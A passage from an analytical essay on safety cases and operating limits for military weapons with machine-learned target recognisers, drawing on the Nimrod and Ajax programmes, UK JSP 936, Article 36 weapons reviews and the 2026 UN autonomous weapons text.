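The best way to save time is to reuse existing work. Most urgent purchases start from something that already exists, according to an American study cited by Cant and Mahony. Cant and Mahony distinguish three kinds of urgent change, which differ in how much of the old safety case still applies.

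A new acquisition has no safety case to reuse, but it can still be quick if the product is simple, such as a flak jacket made of a new material, or if civilian certification covers most of the risk, as with a bus that soldiers will drive on ordinary roads. A complex commercial product is much harder because the manufacturer may never have written a safety case and may refuse to disclose the design. The analysis can then take longer than it would for something the forces designed themselves.

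Safety work can usually be shortened most for an in-service modification, because most of the system stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, engineers replace a two-laser unit in a ship's targeting system with a newer three-laser unit. If each new laser works like the old ones, the team may only have to recheck the hazard analysis. If the supplier cannot provide comparable design evidence for the new unit, the team will have much more to do.

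When the operational context changes, the same equipment is used in a new place or for a new purpose. This can be the hardest kind of change, though it looks like the easiest, because all three layers contain assumptions about the surroundings. The ship's system depends on friendly people and aircraft staying inside prohibited areas. On land, where people are crowded together and move unpredictably, the forces would struggle to set up such areas, and the argument that relies on them would fail.

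### Retraining and new theatres

The paper predates most learned components in weapons, so applying these categories to them is an inference. Retraining a recogniser appears to be a small in-service modification, because the camera, airframe and arming software stay the same, and the new network takes the same images and produces the same kind of output. Judged only by the parts changed, it appears even smaller than changing a laser.

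The old case for the laser remains valid only if the new unit works like the old one, which engineers can check by measuring its beam. They have no comparable check for a neural network. Retraining can alter any of its weights, so a change made to improve one kind of recognition can affect another. If the developers retrain the example munition's recogniser to find armoured vehicles under camouflage netting, it may find more of them but also start to propose tarpaulin-covered tractors as targets. The hazard analysis and most of the architecture would still apply after the update, but the evidence about the recogniser would not until somebody had tested the new version.

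This is consistent with long-standing practice for other systems. Kelly and McDermid hold in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that a team must assess every design change for its effect on the original safety argument. That assessment saves little testing for a retrained network, because retraining could affect any of its outputs.

A new theatre causes a different problem. For most equipment, engineers can list what has changed in the surroundings. A learned component also depends on its old surroundings, because its parameters were fitted to images of them. If a unit takes the munition from northern Europe to a desert, the buses, the light and the shape of the roads all change, and nobody can tell from the network which of those features it was relying on. If the unit retrains the network on local images to correct for this, both the component and its context have changed,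 and the earlier trials support neither.

An update is less serious if the architecture already assumes that the recogniser may be wrong on every flight, because a new version then cannot weaken the safety case. The more the case depends on the recogniser performing well, the less of it a team can reuse after retraining.

### Nimrod: an urgent change that stayed

The Nimrod patrol aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 had been urgently modified 24 years earlier. In April 1982, Britain needed its Nimrods to support operations in the Falklands War, far from any base. Cant and Mahony, drawing on Haddon-Cave's review, recount that engineers fitted the aircraft to refuel in flight, which extended its endurance to 20 hours. This modified an aircraft already in service and also changed the context in which it was used.

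Some of the existing refuelling pipes ran through a compartment next to a fuel tank, close to a duct full of very hot air. They had not been used during flight before 1982, but after the modification they carried fuel while the aircraft was flying. Engineers revised the design in 1989 to meet the ministry's airworthiness standard, but the pipes and the duct remained close together. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely collected in the compartment as a result of refuelling, and that the duct had ignited it.

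BAE Systems had another chance to find the problem when it wrote the safety case in the early 2000s, but the fire hazard from the duct was among those it left open or did not assess properly. Haddon-Cave blamed the wider organisation too, saying that financial pressure and business targets had distracted the ministry from airworthiness after a defence review in 1998. The replacement aircraft was also late, and without that delay this Nimrod would probably have retired before 2006.

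Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He said they were too long and obscure, had too little input from operators, and tended to start from the assumption that the equipment was safe. He wanted short "risk cases" that focused on the most serious hazards. Cant and Mahony disliked the new name but agreed that a case should begin with evidence of danger.

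Haste was only part of the cause of the accident, since the ministry had more than two decades to correct the 1982 design. The urgent change became permanent, and people who came later treated it as part of an aircraft with a long record of safe flying. The Nimrod had no learned software, but the same thing could easily happen to a weapon that has it. For example, a learned tracker might at first only draw a box on the operator's screen. After an urgent update, the munition might follow that box whenever the data link drops. The tracker would be identical and its good record would be genuine, but a mistake that used to be a nuisance could now kill somebody.

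### Ajax: injuries after repeated assurances

Ajax, a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army, was never an urgent purchase. The Army originally expected it in 2017, and the programme shows that even a very slow project can be declared a success too early.

Officials had plenty of warning about Ajax. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Lessons Learned Review* (2022), an internal review in December 2021 found failings in how the ministry had handled health and safety concerns from the trials. The barrister Clive Sheldon then led an outside review, which the ministry published in June 2023 with 24 recommendations. The minister responsible, Pollard (2026, *General Dynamics*), told Parliament that on 23 July 2025 the vehicle met the criteria for initial operating capability, which it needs before a squadron can deploy. The Army declared that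 capability in September.

Luke Pollard had doubts, and the day before he announced the milestone in November he asked the SRO, three senior Army officers and the National Armaments Director for reassurance about safety. They gave it, according to a later review (Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). Shortly afterwards the Army took Ajax on an exercise called Titan Storm and had to stop after eight days, when 33 soldiers (31 or 35 in other accounts) reported symptoms of noise and vibration injuries. Pollard suspended training and, later, trials. In January 2026 he withdrew the initial operating capability, and the SRO lost the post after a review found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level" (Markson, 2026, *‘Angry is an understatement’*).

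According to Civil Service World's *MoD planning 'phased approach' to Ajax restart*, noise and vibration had stayed below the legal exposure limits. The Army's investigators found no single cause but pointed to a combination of loose or missing bolts, wrong track tension, cold, poor air inside the vehicles and differences in crew training. Most of the soldiers had temporary symptoms, and all had returned to normal duties by late April. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), a panel of 51 independent experts agreed in July that the vehicle was safe when crews operated and maintained it within the correct parameters, but made 41 recommendations.

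Members of Parliament were less satisfied with that formula. Forces News' *MOD accused of placing unrealistic expectations on troops operating Ajax armoured vehicles* reports that the Public Accounts Committee thought the ministry was asking too much of soldiers while the underlying noise and vibration problems remained. The committee also complained that the ministry had not clearly explained how the exercise exceeded the vehicle's design parameters. If a trained unit on a planned exercise in England cannot stay within those parameters, a safety case that depends on them does not describe how soldiers will use the vehicle.

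Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, published the most critical review on 30 November 2026. He found that the vehicles were well short of the quality needed for operations when the Army declared them ready. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes his judgement that leaders had often disregarded concerns raised by staff. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, and blamed optimism bias, poor communication and weak assurance. Simcock also noted that Sheldon had already identified many of the same faults, although the programme's leaders had all changed since. On the same day, the ministry added £2.2 billion to the budget, mostly for support and maintenance, and kept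 the programme going.

Parts of the Ajax story apply to weapons that contain neural networks, although it has no bearing on how those networks fail. A manufacturer could truthfully describe a recogniser as safe within the conditions it was trained for. Crews can check bolts and track tension, but have no simple way to check whether a particular street resembles the training images. The soldiers in Ajax felt ill and could report it, which stopped the exercise within days. A munition's errors mostly injure people at the other end of the data link, whom the crew may never hear from. The forces would have to look for such errors, and if they ignored complaints from their own soldiers, they will probably be worse at finding harm to strangers.

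### How fast the current routes are

Armed forces now advertise their speed, but they measure it in different ways. *Braker Breakthrough* (2026), published by the US Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), describes the Braker, a bunker-busting warhead for small drones. It quotes the project manager as saying that his team went from concept to live fire in two weeks. Engineers began the design in early March 2026. They assembled about a dozen warheads, fired one at a makeshift bunker and gave Army leaders a live demonstration on 26 March.

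The team still did some safety work, carrying out transfer and compatibility tests. In explosives engineering, these usually check that the detonation passes along properly and that the explosive does not react with the materials around it. The department does not mention a safety release, a hazard analysis or a decision to field the warhead. A press article would often leave such things out, so the omission does not prove that the Army skipped them. Without evidence of those steps, however, the two weeks can be quoted only as the time to a demonstration, not as the time to a weapon that units can use.

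Soldiers have also built their own munition, a 3D-printed explosive container called the "Dragoon bomb". The US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment used it in a live drone strike in Germany on 30 September 2026. TechRadar's *US Army shows off its in-house 'Dragoons' drone with 3D-printed bombs* (2026) reports that the work had taken more than two years, so it was not rushed. The soldiers added an electronic safety mechanism and carried out the strike on a military training area with no contractor present. The article does not describe a formal safety review or name anyone who accepted the risk.

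Soldiers can easily change the bomb, which is useful to them but complicates the safety case. The test used 250 grams of explosive, but the container holds nearly two pounds, more than three times as much. Soldiers can also fill it with ball bearings or reshape the charge to attack armour. Each version would injure people at a different distance, so the single test supports the safety case for only one of them.

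The US Drone Dominance programme is much larger. It grew out of an order that Hegseth signed in July 2025, which let colonels buy and test small drones themselves and treated the drones more like ammunition than aircraft. In the first of the programme's Gauntlet competitions, in February and March 2026, military operators flew the competitors' drones at Fort Benning in Georgia, and the department planned to receive the winners' drones over the following five months. The programme therefore keeps a trial by users and shortens the time between that trial and mass orders. But a competition is designed to rank drones by performance, and the order totals do not show which hazards were still unresolved or who had accepted them.

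The British government set a similar pace in its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, promising to sign contracts within three months for the rapid exploitation of commercial technology. Signing a contract only starts the safety work, and the ministry still requires a safety case. Buyers also tend to skip integration work in urgent purchases, but it matters more for learned components because they often depend on another system's camera or map.

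Ukraine separates permission to use a drone from full acceptance. A weapon normally needs state trials before the forces adopt it. During the war, the defence ministry has used a shorter procedure that approves a model for use after fewer tests, and officials have spoken of approvals in weeks. Units also fly drones donated by volunteers or modified in their own workshops, some of which never go through the ministry. Other countries should be careful about copying this approach. Ukrainian soldiers die when drones do not arrive, and they use most of the drones near a front line that civilians have largely left. In a country at peace, a delay does less harm and an unsafe drone can do more.

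### Waiting, restricting or waiving

A duty holder who lacks some of the evidence for a weapon can wait for the rest, field the weapon under restrictions until a fixed date, or field it on a waiver that accepts the shortfall. Waiting lets the team finish the work and correct the problems it finds. Cant and Mahony report that some forces have gone further and refused urgently bought systems because the safety risk was too high.

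Waiting also kills people, and it improves safety only if somebody uses the time to gather evidence and acts on the results. The official inquiry into the Iraq war found in 2016 that the Ministry of Defence had been slow to respond to roadside bombs, and that it should not have tolerated the delays in supplying better protected patrol vehicles. The ordinary process was not about to produce a replacement. The National Audit Office's *The cost-effective delivery of an armoured vehicle capability* (2011) lists three armoured vehicle projects that the ministry cancelled or suspended between 2001 and 2008, after spending £321 million on them. Another project, which became Ajax, was then not due to deliver vehicles until 2017.

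Suppose that a unit would lose two soldiers over three months because it did not have the example munition, and that it would have launched 200 of them in that time. If each unsafe attack kills one person, fielding the munition at once saves lives on a simple count only if fewer than one launch in 100 ends in an unsafe attack, so the duty holder needs to know whether the rate is that low. The 60 clean trial flights cannot settle this, because a munition with a rate of exactly one in 100 would get through 60 flights without an unsafe attack about 55% of the time. This count also gives every death equal weight, although the soldiers accepted some danger when they enlisted and the bystanders did not.

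Restrictions can change that calculation. The duty holder might release the munition to one brigade for 90 days, only for daylight attacks on vehicles in an area without civilians, and forbid any change to the recogniser. The troops would get most of the benefit where they need it most, and the risk would depend less on the recogniser. Meanwhile, the team could collect local images and finish the missing tests. Ajax returned under a version of this approach in April 2026, when Pollard allowed the Army to accept vehicles again under what he called "strict new controls", according to Forces News' *Army's acceptance of Ajax back on track*.

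The expiry date matters because units must stop using the munition unless the duty holder signs again, even if everybody is too busy to make a decision. Without a date, the temporary permission continues, as it did for the Nimrod's refuelling system. A date would not necessarily have saved the Nimrod, because two reviews of the aircraft, one by engineers in 1989 and one for its safety case, left the danger in place. Renewal therefore has to depend on specific evidence, such as results from the missing tests, and not just on another signature.

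The main objection to expiry dates is that they can fall in the middle of a battle. No responsible commander will take a working weapon away from troops under attack because its paperwork has expired, and after a few automatic extensions the date no longer limits use. It would help to hold the review a month before expiry and to have a more senior person approve each further extension. Restrictions also fail if crews cannot tell when they apply. Crews can follow a ban on use in towns, but they would have to guess what a ban on "scenes unlike the training data" covers.

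A waiver is the fastest choice and is sometimes the right one. If the team knows that the munition's battery sometimes catches fire, and a new battery is six months away, a senior officer can reasonably accept that risk for soldiers who are about to be attacked. Cant and Mahony recognise that commanders in combat regularly put their people at risk to achieve a mission and may override a safety procedure to do so. A written waiver at least records what is missing and who agreed to go without it. But a waiver is a poor way to deal with an untested recogniser, because the officer would be accepting a danger that nobody has been able to describe. The duty holder should instead restrict the munition to places where the recogniser's mistakes can't harm civilians, or wait if there are none.

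## Setting the hazards and the operating limits

A duty holder can restrict a munition to places where its mistakes will not harm civilians, but only after somebody has listed the mistakes and described the places. Hazard analysis produces the list, and the description becomes part of the operating limits. Both are harder to write for a weapon than for a lorry, because most of the ways a weapon can kill people are intended, so the team cannot identify hazards just by listing everything about it that could kill.

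### Stating a hazard when harm is the purpose

In Cant and Mahony, the Australian analysts of a ship's radar and laser system defined a hazard as "radiates into a prohibited area", which is an event that testers can count. "Emits a dangerous beam" would be a less useful definition, because that happens every time the system works as it should, and the only way to prevent it is to switch the system off.

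The new wording covers friendly people and aircraft only while they stay inside those areas. If a helicopter pilot strays outside, the beam can injure the crew without the hazard, as defined, occurring. The team therefore has to describe the surroundings as carefully as the machine. For the ship, Cant and Mahony include its helicopters, where sailors stand, nearby friendly vessels, the weather and the sea state.

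For a munition, "the warhead explodes" is as useless a description of a hazard as "emits a dangerous beam". The team has to describe the hazard as harm to the wrong person or object, in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The list should include attacks outside the approved area or class of targets, and attacks after the operator has cancelled. Timing is easy to forget, but it matters because soldiers who were a lawful target may have surrendered ten minutes later.

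The ship's method only partly works for the munition. Friendly forces can send their positions to a ship's computers, which use them to identify areas to avoid. But civilians do not report their positions to an army attacking nearby, so the munition's team has to rely on a camera, and on whatever interprets its images, to tell a farmer's vehicle from an enemy's.

### Hazards of three kinds of system

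A learned component adds the hazard of misrecognition to a loitering munition. The recogniser might label a grain lorry as a rocket launcher, and the operator might agree. Even after the operator confirms the right vehicle, the munition may switch to another one that passes in front during the dive. A team that listed only "operator confirms a civilian vehicle" as a hazard would miss this switch, which the operator might have no time to correct.

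Jamming often cuts data links in war, so the team has to decide what the munition does when it loses its link and list the dangers of that choice. If it carries on, it may attack a vehicle that the operator was about to reject as a target. If it circles and waits for the link to return, its battery may run out over a village. If it dives into the ground, the area below has to be empty.

Many commercial drones fly home when they lose contact, which is dangerous if they carry a warhead. A munition can also turn back because of a navigation fault or because someone entered the wrong coordinates. The requirement that the example munition's warhead must not arm within 200 metres of the launcher doesn't cover these cases, because a munition that armed correctly five kilometres away and then flew back would still be armed when it reached its crew. The team needs a further requirement that the warhead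 disarm on the way back.

Warheads that fail to explode remain dangerous after the flight. If one warhead in 50 fails, 200 launches leave about four unexploded warheads in fields, where farmers, children and bomb disposal teams may find them. Range staff clear them after a trial, so a trial can end without injuries even if the failure rate would be unacceptable in a war.

The people most at risk from an unmanned ground vehicle are usually the troops walking beside it. Its detector has to detect soldiers in camouflage who may be crouching or lying in grass. The necessary detection range depends on speed. A vehicle moving at *v* metres per second, with a delay of *t* seconds before it brakes and a deceleration of *a* metres per second squared, needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. With a one-second delay and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is about 11 metres at 20 km/h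 and 4 metres at 10 km/h. If the detector reliably detects a crouching soldier only within 8 metres, the team can lower the speed limit instead of waiting for a better detector.

Unintended movement has mostly conventional causes. The vehicle may roll on a slope, or start while a mechanic is working in front of it. It may also regain its data link and carry out a command that the operator sent a minute earlier. The team can handle these hazards as it would on any remotely controlled machine.

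An armed vehicle also needs firing arcs, the directions in which its weapon may fire. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun on an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa swung out of its arc while firing and killed nine soldiers. The army blamed a mechanical failure. On a moving vehicle, the weapon can hit friendly troops even if the gun mount works. A 60-degree arc ahead of the vehicle is safe while the vehicle faces the enemy, but covers friendly infantry once the vehicle turns round. The team therefore has to define the arcs relative to the ground, so the vehicle must track its position and heading, and somebody must keep the positions of the troops up to date.

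A weapon that selects its own targets has all the hazards of whatever carries it. It also adds another, because civilians may arrive after a soldier activates it and nobody checks the scene just before the attack. Suppose civilian vehicles reach a stretch of track at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives within *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*T*/2), which is about 4% for a five-minute wait and 39% for an hour. A commander who saw an empty track before activating the weapon knows much less about it an hour later, however good the recogniser is.

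An object can become protected from attack without any change that a camera could detect. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time. The bus looks the same throughout, but it is protected once the soldiers have stopped using it and it carries only civilians again. The organisation therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it doubts that they could reliably spare civilians or combatants who are wounded or surrendering.

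Enemy behaviour belongs on the list too. Troops who know that a weapon is overhead may respond by abandoning a vehicle, putting out decoys, or parking next to an occupied house. Even objects that are military by nature cause difficulties, since some armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers.

### The example munition's limits and target

The example munition is small enough for a crew of two to launch from a tube. Its battery lasts 30 minutes, and its camera sends video to an operator. The recogniser proposes a vehicle, and the munition dives on it when the operator confirms it. The figures below are invented, and a real team would have to justify each one from tests.

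| Condition | Operating limit | How the crew checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Open farmland within 10 km of the launcher and at least 500 m from any mapped building | Map loaded before launch |
| Light and weather | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, no lying snow | Clock, weather report and camera |
| Targets | Six named types of tracked armoured vehicle, excluding ambulances | Operator's view before confirming |
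| People nearby | No civilian seen within 200 m of the target in the previous two minutes | Camera |
| Data link | Video delay under half a second; attack stops if the link drops before the final dive | Delay shown on the display |
| Time | Attack begins within 20 minutes of launch | Timer |
| Version | Version 3 of the recogniser | Build label |

Within these limits, the safety target is at most one unsafe attack per 1,000 launches. An attack is unsafe if the munition hits anything other than an operator-confirmed vehicle of an approved type, or if it attacks outside the approved area or time. Battery fires and unexploded warheads need separate safety targets. If half of all unsafe attacks each killed one person, the munition would cause up to one such death per 2,000 launches. An army that launched 60,000 would expect up to 60 unsafe attacks and 30 deaths.

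The team can then work out how the limits affect whether the system meets the target. Let *n* be the number of civilian vehicles that the camera sees in a flight, *r* the share of them that the recogniser wrongly proposes, and *c* the share of those proposals that the operator wrongly confirms. When *n* × *r* × *c* is small, it is roughly the chance that a flight ends in an attack on a civilian vehicle. Near a busy road, with 20 vehicles, *r* at one in 100 and *c* at one in 50, it is 4 in 1,000, four times the whole target. Over quiet farmland, with two vehicles and the same *r* and *c*, it is 0.4 in 1,000.

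*c* is the least reliable of these numbers, because the operator looks at the same video as the recogniser and may make the same mistake. If the operator confirmed one in ten of the recogniser's wrong proposals, there would be 2 unsafe attacks per 1,000 launches even over the quiet farmland.

Cant and Mahony would be wary of this calculation. They complain that engineers often present a judgement as a hard number to give it unearned authority, and they consider quantitative risk assessment technically inadequate for software. The Australian standard does not require it. Haddon-Cave gave a similar warning in his review of the Nimrod accident. Their criticism applies to *r* and *c* if the team has guessed them. But without a target, nobody could say how much testing is enough, or when the munition has become too dangerous to keep using. The target is useful as a requirement to test against,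 as long as nobody presents it as a measured result.

### How operating limits fail

Vague wording is the easiest fault to correct, by replacing it with distances and times. Two crews could read "good visibility", "rural area" or "few civilians" differently and both believe that they had complied. But crews can't measure everything that matters. A camera can't see a family inside a barn, so the example munition's limit refers to civilians *seen* within 200 metres, and the safety case has to estimate how many people the camera will miss.

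Crews cannot check whether a scene resembles the training images, so the team has to express that condition through things they can see, such as season, ground cover and types of vehicle. This will leave out some relevant differences, because a network may depend on shadows or textures that a soldier would never notice.

Operating limits can also be too general. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British accident board found that the classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A recogniser trained on every armoured vehicle in the world might have the same fault. Engineers could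 read the Patriot's criteria afterwards because they were written rules, but nobody could find the fault by reading a recogniser's weights.

Each condition can be within its limit even when the combination is new to the system. If a team divides each of five conditions (such as sun angle, ground cover, height, visibility and target type) into four bands, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The 60 trial flights could have covered at most 60 of them, or about 6%. Many of the others will be harmless, but the team cannot tell which from the limits alone.

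Enemies make all of this worse because, unlike snow, they react to the system. Soldiers hang nets and weld frames on their vehicles to confuse the recogniser. Enemy commanders who learn that the munition stays 500 metres away from buildings will park beside buildings. The munition then becomes useless there, and its users will want to relax the limit where a mistake would be worst. A geofence, a boundary that the software enforces, can stop a crew from breaching the limit in a hurry, but it cannot stop the chain of command from changing the limit.

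US Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this problem by requiring testers to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. This is also a good requirement for the example munition's trials, but no test team can think of everything an enemy will try. The operating limits therefore need a condition that suspends them, such as crews reporting a new type of decoy.

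### The safety case and the weapons review

A weapons review has a narrower purpose than a safety case. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, while the United States reviews weapons under its own policy without being a party. Reviewers generally consider the normal or expected use of a weapon and do not try to foresee every misuse.

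Suppose the example munition is sent to attack an armoured vehicle in a field. If it hits a tractor by mistake, that is an accident, and the safety case must cover it. If the commander foresees that hitting the armoured vehicle could also kill a farmer nearby, the commander must judge before the attack whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Nobody can make that judgement earlier, in a safety case or a weapons review. If nobody could direct the munition at a particular military target, the weapons reviewers should reject it as indiscriminate, even if it never injured its own crew.

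A literal reader of the Ministry of Defence's definition could call the farmer's death an accident, because the commander did not intend it. The safety case should therefore explicitly exclude harm that a commander foresaw and judged lawful, but include harm that occurred because the munition behaved differently from what the commander was told.

Mistaking a tractor for a military vehicle is the hazard most likely to be missed by both the legal review and the safety case. International law sets no maximum error rate, so a legal reviewer can find that crews are able to aim the munition at individual vehicles and approve it for open country without asking how often it picks the wrong one. The safety team, meanwhile, may regard civilian deaths in combat as a matter for lawyers and concentrate on battery fires and premature explosions. Each team would then have completed its document by its own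 standards, but neither would have measured how the recogniser classifies tractors.

Safety engineers have good reason to cover the misrecognised tractor in the safety case. Cant and Mahony's evaluator would reject an analysis of an explosive round that ignored impacts outside the target area, and misrecognising a tractor is the same kind of event. McDermid and colleagues go further by including ethical acceptability in their safety framework. These engineers treat the person harmed as a member of the public, regardless of which side of the front line that person lives on.

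Lawyers consider the same errors a legal matter. The ICRC links an autonomous weapon's predictability and reliability to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, reasoning that a commander who can't anticipate a weapon's effects can't limit them as the law requires. On this view, a legal review is incomplete without the recogniser's error rate.

Lawyers may also draw the boundary of the weapon more widely than engineers do. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari considers networks in which one sensor finds a target, another checks it and a weapon elsewhere attacks it, with the roles changing during the fight. He thinks that states might have to review sensors and analysis software under Article 36 just because they may supply data to such a weapon, and says it is unclear whether governments intended this. A safety team also has difficulty deciding where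 the system ends. If a separate reconnaissance drone directs the example munition to a search area, errors in the drone's software affect *n*, the number of civilian vehicles that the munition encounters.

Defence ministries' rules treat misrecognition as a safety matter, at least on paper. The British definition of an accident covers unintended harm to anyone, and MIL-STD-882E also covers unintentional death and injury. Directive 3000.09 has a useful term, "unintended engagement", for force used against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. The term covers the tractor in both legal and engineering analysis. The directive also requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended engagement.

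Both processes therefore cover harm from misrecognition, but no rule described so far requires figures from one to be passed to the other. The team should establish the error rate in the safety case and give it to the legal reviewer, along with the conditions under which they measured it. Any conditions the reviewer sets, such as a ban on use near towns, should then go into the operating limits word for word. The timing allows this, since UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute whose summary places legal reviews and assurance both in the procurement phase.

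Commercial secrecy could still prevent the exchange. An automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026 records Türkiye insisting that nothing in the new UN text should require states to share source code or training data. An importing country's legal reviewer may get a brochure and an overall accuracy figure, and learn little from either about how the system handles tractors.

### The UN text of September 2026

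On the night of 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the convention's 128 member states reached consensus and that the text is not binding. The text sets out elements that states could later use to build an instrument.

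The experts describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that whether a system fits this description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The example munition appears to fall outside the description because its operator must confirm every target. If its software contained a mode that skipped the confirmation, the munition would probably fit the description, even if every crew left that mode off.

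The GGE on LAWS changed its wording on testing several times. The December draft of its *Rolling text* (2025) said that states "should" conduct testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of use in operational environments, so that people understood the weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects. It said states should also review any modification that significantly affected how the weapon identified, selected or engaged targets, and should try to prevent bias in data sets. The draft did not specify a number of tests or an acceptable error rate.

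The July 2026 draft was stronger. According to the ICRC, it included tests in realistic and variable environments and a requirement that the identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable. These provisions come close to what a safety case for a learned component would contain. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair changed the wording on 3 September from ensuring that people understand a weapon to ensuring that it *can be* understood, explaining that understanding is difficult to ensure.

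More was cut in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It campaigns for a treaty, but the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that Austria also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

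When in den Bosch presented the adopted text a few days later, he described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That supports the case for testing, since nobody can understand a recogniser's effects in snow without evidence from snow. But a government could claim to comply by giving crews a summary of whatever trials it had run. The requirement is too general for a duty holder to judge from it whether 60 flights are enough or which conditions they should have covered.

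The duty to carry out legal reviews uses the word "must", but its force is uncertain. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that such wording only reflects each state's existing obligations. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants states to choose their own methods of human control. By contrast, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had urged states in March to put the draft's measures on reviews and testing into a legally binding instrument.

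In November the convention's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. A binding international rule on testing is therefore unlikely before late 2028. If an army fields a munition sooner, its own government's rules will determine how much evidence, and what kind, must support the munition's operating limits.

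## Building the argument for the learned component

The British rules for learned components are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. Here too the ministry accepts that machine learning can break the trace from requirements to software, and it says the break often comes at the low-level requirements, which would normally set out how the software will meet the high-level ones. A team can still write a high-level software requirement, such as "the recogniser proposes only the six approved types".

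A team in that position must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The image specification therefore partly replaces the missing low-level requirements. For the example munition, it might require 2,000 images of each approved vehicle and 20,000 of farm vehicles, all taken from above in daylight. A reviewer can check that these images exist and resemble what crews will see. Most of the argument must address whether a network trained on them has learned the right thing, which is much harder to check.

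### What is compulsory

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice that a team applies as far as it can. Several of the items that matter most for a learned component are only recommended.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Analyse the hazards that AI introduces and pass new ones to the system's safety process | Include data failures in the analysis |
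| Data sets | Produce separate training, test and verification data, and record where all data came from | Keep the sets independent, and collect verification data separately where possible |
| Inside the operating limits | Demonstrate performance across the limits, at their edges and in realistic unusual cases | Measure how much of the limits the tests covered |
| Outside the operating limits | Demonstrate safe behaviour | Include departures from the limits in the risk analysis |
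| Suppliers | Require evidence of competence, and arguments for any third-party software | Consider contract terms on access to data and algorithms |

A team could do everything in the middle column and still omit data failures from its hazard analysis, such as wrong labels, a season missing from the training data, or images that predate the enemy's current vehicles. Old data may already have contributed to deaths. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) repeats an allegation that an American strike on a school during the Iran war relied on out-of-date data. Reportedly, an algorithm identified the target and the people overseeing it missed the error.

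Developers train the network on the training data and use the test data to decide when it is good enough. A separate team then checks it on the verification data. If the developers try 50 versions and keep the one with the best test score, that score is partly luck, and the team can measure how much only with images that weren't used to choose the version.

Independence is a "should" rather than a requirement, which matters because separate data sets can easily be nearly identical. A camera recording 30 frames a second photographs one parked tractor hundreds of times in a single pass. If software sorts those frames at random into three sets, the same tractor will appear in all of them, and a good verification score may only show that the recogniser has memorised it.

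Demonstrating safe behaviour outside the operating limits is probably the hardest compulsory item, because the range of possible inputs outside them is unlimited. A team can show the recogniser snow, towns and fishing boats, and check that it proposes nothing. But neural networks often give confident labels to things unlike anything in their training, and the team can test only a selection of these, so it has to argue that the selection was fair.

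Coverage figures can support that kind of argument. The ministry suggests measuring how much of the operating limits, the requirements and the model's internal structure the tests have covered. For a neural network, internal coverage usually means the share of its artificial neurons that the test images activate. A high share means that the tests exercised most of the network, but its answers could still be wrong.

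The ministry recognises that some AI cannot comply with every requirement, and lets a team tailor even the "must" requirements if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. It also states that AI "must not be adopted" where the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk, but gives no threshold. A team may argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or equipment it replaces. For the munition, that would mean measuring how often operators mistake tractors for armoured vehicles when they search without the recogniser.

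### How far the ministry has got

In the cover note, the ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A safety case for the munition should therefore list the requirements the team has not met, since a general statement that the project follows JSP 936 could mean very little.

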